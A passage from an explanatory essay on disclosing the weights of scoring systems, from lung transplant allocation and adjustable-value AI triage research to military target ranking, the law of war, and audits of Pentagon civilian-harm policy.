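Weights are only part of such a score, because a scale determines how many of the available points each patient gets. Suppose that 5 points out of 100 go to patients who are hard to match. One scale might give all 5 to the hardest tenth of patients and nothing to anyone else, and another might rise evenly, so that a patient in the middle gets 2.5. The published weight is 5% in both cases. This matters in practice because the OPTN does change its scales. It changed the blood-type scale in September 2023, about six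 months after the launch, to improve access to transplants. The date comes from the *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, published by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* announces a further change, which merges two travel scales into one and recalculates every patient's score.

The early results are encouraging. About a third of transplants under the new score went to the most urgent group, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. ConsultantLive reports that researchers at a 2025 conference found fewer of the sickest patients were dying on the waiting list. These results compare the periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed. They also don't show the effect of publishing the formula, because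 a secret formula with the same weights would have sent the lungs to the same people. Without the consultation, though, the designers might not have chosen those weights.

A military ranking system would be harder to open up in this way. Patients, doctors and donors broadly agree on the purpose of a transplant system, and patients can take part in the consultation. Families living near a target have at least as much at stake, but an army is unlikely to consult them about how much weight the system should give their lives.

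### Triage advice with adjustable values

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment for decisions that competent people disagree about, such as whom to treat first after an attack. It aims to describe a trusted decision-maker by a set of attributes and fit an algorithm's recommendations to those attributes. The values then come from a person the users have chosen instead of from a single supposedly correct answer.

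Published research on medical triage shows how this can work. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) built a set of scenarios with several possible answers, each labelled as high or low on an attribute. The researchers chose the attributes from earlier literature and from interviews with triage experts. There are six:

- following protocol
- fairness
- aversion to risk
- continuing care for current patients
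- moral desert, or what a patient deserves
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good overall

In one scenario, a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are more serious. *ALIGN* (2025) found that a language model with no special instructions chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers set it to high moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first, giving his greater "moral merit" as the reason.

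The setting clearly changed the recommendation. A medic could object that injuries, not character, should decide the order, but only if the medic knew about the setting. Patients ranked second would presumably never learn which setting had put them there.

A setting's name can also be clearer than the instruction behind it. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which tests another method on the same attributes, includes a setting called "low fairness". Its instruction describes an algorithm whose priorities reflect "the unique demands and ethical considerations of such an environment". An officer who read that sentence without the label might well approve it.

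These tests measure whether a model follows a chosen attribute, not whether its advice is good. The 2024 scenarios also mostly examine one attribute at a time. In a real emergency, fairness can conflict with saving the most lives, and two models that both follow "high fairness" might give up very different numbers of lives for it.

### What the law requires

The law of war contains no general duty to publish a ranker's weights or a civilian casualty limit, but it places duties on the people who plan an attack, and some of these are hard to meet without knowing what the software takes into account. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires planners to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. It also requires them to choose the target that puts civilians in least danger when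 several offer a similar military advantage.

This second duty requires comparing options, so a commander who sees only the top of a list that ignores civilians can easily fail to meet it. The United States has not joined the protocol. Just Security explains that the protocol's main targeting rules still reflect customary law, which binds all states, though the US government has disputed that customary law includes the duty to choose the least dangerous target.

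Proportionality also depends on information that a score may lack. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that the advantage of an attack varies with the level of war it affects, from a single battle to a whole campaign. A bridge may matter greatly to a battalion commander but little to the general running the war. If developers give it a fixed value of 80 points, that value will be wrong for at least one of them. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of such systems and enough time to verify the targets they produce.

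Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. States and scholars disagree about whether this includes software that only makes recommendations. One reason to exclude such software is that it doesn't fire anything. But if an army plans its attacks around a ranking system, the system is arguably part of its method of warfare, and a review of only the weapons would miss how the army chose its targets. Article 36 does not require states that review such software to publish the results.

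US policy on autonomous weapons leaves a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but does not cover decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has urged states since 2021 to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It is less strict about decision-support software, which it wants to support human judgement, not replace it. A force could claim to meet that standard while telling its officers nothing about the weights.

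Two American laws require some disclosure about the use of force, but neither requires a figure for how many civilian deaths a commander may accept. One requires the White House to report each year on changes to the legal and policy rules for using force. The report for 2025 names the strike policy that President Trump restored but does not describe the policy's standards. For the criteria that make a person a lawful target, the only entry is "No change". The other law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, with a way for the public to report them and a process for learning from mistakes.

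### What an enemy could learn

Armed forces have a serious reason for secrecy. Publishing a rule that protects civilians can put them in more danger if fighters respond by staying close to them. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that after the Obama administration announced it would avoid strikes near civilians, an Islamic State fighter would never travel "without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back".

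The risk depends on what an army reveals. An enemy who knows that the limit is five can keep six civilians nearby and expect the strike to need higher approval. A deduction of 2 points per death has no cutoff, so keeping six civilians nearby protects him only slightly more than keeping five. Details of the evidence are even easier to exploit, because fighters can change the habits that raise their scores. They would gain much less from learning that a system ranks aircraft by arrival time without counting civilian deaths, because nothing they do with nearby civilians would change the order.

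Governments also publish some values on purpose. Ukraine classifies its list of points, but Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister* reports Fedorov's announcement that a drone pilot was worth twice as much as an infantryman. He added that enemy pilots "no longer feel safe", so he evidently thought that threatening them was more important than keeping the value secret.

The need to keep a tradeoff secret from the enemy doesn't justify hiding it from an army's own commanders and lawyers. A commander who already sees classified targets could also see what the ranking maximises, what it leaves out, and how many people it wrongly flags at each threshold. The argument for withholding the exact weights from the staff who enter the data is stronger, because without knowing the weights, the advisers in Vietnam could hardly steer a hamlet towards a particular grade. A force could still tell these staff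 what the score leaves out without giving them the formula.

Old figures are also less sensitive than current ones. The limit of 30 from Iraq reached the public through WikiLeaks, and Gersten later described other limits openly. An army could release its limits and weights some years after a campaign, together with the deaths it had expected and the deaths it later confirmed. Historians could then check the tradeoffs without relying on leaks. The army would have to withhold any figure it still used.

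For current systems, the most practical compromise is an auditor who can see secret material and publishes the findings without the details. The Pentagon's inspector general is already such an auditor. In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published a partly redacted evaluation of the department's plan to reduce civilian harm. The office found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline, and warned that the department might not comply with the civilian casualty policy that federal law requires.

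The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance but had no power to impose it, and the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that it was necessary. Meanwhile, parts of the department had stopped funding a shared platform for data on civilian harm. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre also scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. An auditor could still read a ranker's weights, but would have fewer records for checking how many people died.
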